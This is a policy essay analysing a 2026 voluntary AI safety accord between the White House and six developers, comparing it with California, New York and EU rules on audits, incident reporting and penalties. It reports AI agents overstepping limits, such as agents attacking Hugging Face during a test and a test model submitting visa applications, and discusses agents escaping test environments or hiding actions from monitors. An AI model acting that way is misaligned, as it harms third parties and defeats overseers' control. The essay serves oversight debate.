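In the first step, which responds directly to the summer's incidents, signatories promised to work to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The 2023 commitments focused on models that companies were about to release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release, so a promise about what models do inside the company was overdue.

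Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Speaker Johnson described it more modestly to Scribner and colleagues as a statement of principles that "sets forth expectations". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the accord. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which has the clearest power over companies that mislead their customers.

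The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, nevertheless became a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, runs the working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

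The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told companies that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". They did not say what they would do if a company did either, and they did not discuss new rules at their first meeting.

### Who audits the auditors

The companies had 28 days from the December meeting to hire an auditor. That is enough time to sign a contract but not to decide what the auditor's role should be, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

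No published definition explains who counts as independent, either. A signatory could hire a firm that also sells it security advice, or one founded by its former employees. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting and other work for it, and it failed to stop an enormous fraud there. In 2002 Congress barred auditors of public companies from selling their clients most kinds of consulting, created a board to inspect the auditors, and gave independent directors the job of hiring them. The accord has none of these rules. Its only role for independent directors is to review compliance, and it does not specify how independent they must be of a founder such as Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes at Meta.

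Financial auditors also have accounting standards to apply. An AI audit could mean checking a company against ISO/IEC 42001 to see whether it has a process for managing risk, or testing whether that process works by trying to make the company's agents escape from a test environment. If six companies hire six firms that use different methods, nobody will be able to compare the results.

The controls are just as loosely defined. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies will monitor models "around critical areas". 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) notes that those areas have not yet been fully defined. A company might reasonably monitor a model's attempts to break into other computers but not its attempts to deceive the company's own staff, although an agent that hides its actions is harder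 to stop.

The largest gap is probably that no reported term requires an auditor to publish its findings, or even to send them to the government. If an auditor found that a developer's agents could reach the open internet during tests, it could tell the board committee, which could ask for repairs by the spring. Everyone would have kept the accord, but the hospitals and software companies that the agents might attack would know nothing about the problem. Companies could keep the technical details secret and still publish who carried out the audit, what the auditor saw, and whether it found serious problems.

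### The same companies under binding rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the accord. It covers developers that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and give California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

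New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has a comparable law.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that don't follow the code must prove compliance in some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

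| | Outside check | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment | Auditor hired by the company | None yet | None |
| California's SB 53 | No audit required; the attorney general enforces the law | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | New state office | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
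| EU AI Act and code | External evaluators in most cases; the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The accord calls for an outside auditor, which makes it stricter on that point than California's law, SB 53. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and relies on disclosure to keep them honest. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies have much of the expertise and governments lack the evidence to write detailed rules, so the state trusts companies to manage risks and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The paper concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents.

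OpenAI might not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face under SB 53, even though the law is binding. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. Another part of the definition covers models that deceive their developer, but only in certain circumstances. The accord's promise about unintended access clearly covers the kind of behaviour seen in the attack, because it was written two months afterward.

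Courts may fill some of the gaps. Duball describes a class action in which the plaintiffs argue that the attack broke California's computer-crime law and that OpenAI is liable even though its agents acted autonomously. If they win, the risk of liability will give every signatory a stronger reason to control its agents than a moral obligation to the president does.

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state rules. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify "onerous" state laws for the Justice Department to challenge and to attach conditions to broadband funding, but both tasks were behind schedule by April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Without the state laws, the accord would be the main check on these companies' safety practices in the United States.

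In early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow CAISI to limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but worry that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. By comparison, the companies agreed on the September accord in less than a week.

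### When a promise becomes expensive

That speed is the best argument for voluntary promises. Johnson says rapid advances have made an earlier House report on AI obsolete, and the gap in SB 53 suggests he has a point about detailed rules. Companies also know things legislators don't, such as which internal tools an agent could use to escape. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation but accepts that it leaves questions unanswered.

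Promises can also lead to law. In Seoul, companies agreed to write safety frameworks. California and the EU later required them, and met little resistance on that point because the leading developers already had frameworks. If six companies have already hired auditors and learned what the work costs, that will help a legislator who wants to require audits in 2027.

Critics think this gets the incentives wrong. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Duball also mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI did not act on employees' security warnings in the months before the Hugging Face attack, while executives pushed for faster testing.

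Some companies' safety policies take into account what their competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it promised to say so publicly and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell short, partly because it doubted that pausing alone would help while others carried on. Both positions are understandable, but they make the promises weakest when competition is most intense, which is when the public would most need them.

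A developer has more reason to keep a promise when a breach is more likely to be discovered. As a rough illustration, suppose that keeping a promise delays a model by two months and costs the developer $400 million in sales, while being caught breaking it would cost $1 billion in lost trust. If the chance of discovery is one in five, the expected loss from breaking the promise is $200 million, so the developer gains by breaking it. If published audits raise the chance to three in five, the expected loss rises to $600 million, and the developer does better to keep it.

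A Californian fine of $1 million would hardly change this calculation. SB 53 probably does more good by requiring companies to publish their frameworks and prohibiting false statements about risk than through its penalties. A European fine, by contrast, could reach $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, enough to outweigh the cost of the delay even if the chance of a fine were only about one in three.

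The accord could therefore improve a good deal without becoming law if the signatories agreed to publish their auditors' main findings. Whether they agree may depend on the bills in Congress. Developers accepted voluntary testing in the spring partly because they feared something stricter, and they will have less reason to strengthen the accord if that fear goes away.

### From a domestic promise to an international one

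The 2023 commitments spread quickly beyond the United States. The White House text included a plan to work with allies on an international code of conduct, and the G7's Hiroshima code followed three months later. *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way*, a note from the law firm Crowell that summer, predicted that the commitments would feature in talks among governments. In Seoul, companies from China, South Korea and the Gulf later signed the same text as their American competitors.

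This was possible because the promises did not mention American institutions that foreign companies would have to answer to, the administration wanted other countries to adopt the promises, and Japan, Britain and South Korea each had an upcoming meeting where governments or companies could do so.

The Joint Commitment would be harder to turn into a global agreement. All six signatories are American, an American task force oversees them, and officials have announced no role for foreign governments. The administration also opposes most of the forums that could make the text global. Only two of the six, Anthropic and OpenAI, also signed the Paris Declaration, which includes promises on disclosure and independent evaluation. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed only the Joint Commitment, while Microsoft signed only the declaration.

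Other countries will get some of the benefit anyway. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so if better controls stop its agents from breaking into computers in Texas, they will also protect a hospital in Nairobi. But the hospital gets no rights from this. It can't demand to see the audit, and if the company drops the controls, Kenya's government may find out after everyone else.

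Foreign governments could benefit more from the accord if the signatories let the auditors follow the International Network's guidance on testing and publish results in a common format. Britain's institute could then compare the findings with its own, and a standards committee could build on the method. The signatories could decide this themselves before they set their minimum standards in January. The White House might object, as it did when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to make Britain wait for new models, but the accord would not prevent a company from sending its audit report abroad.
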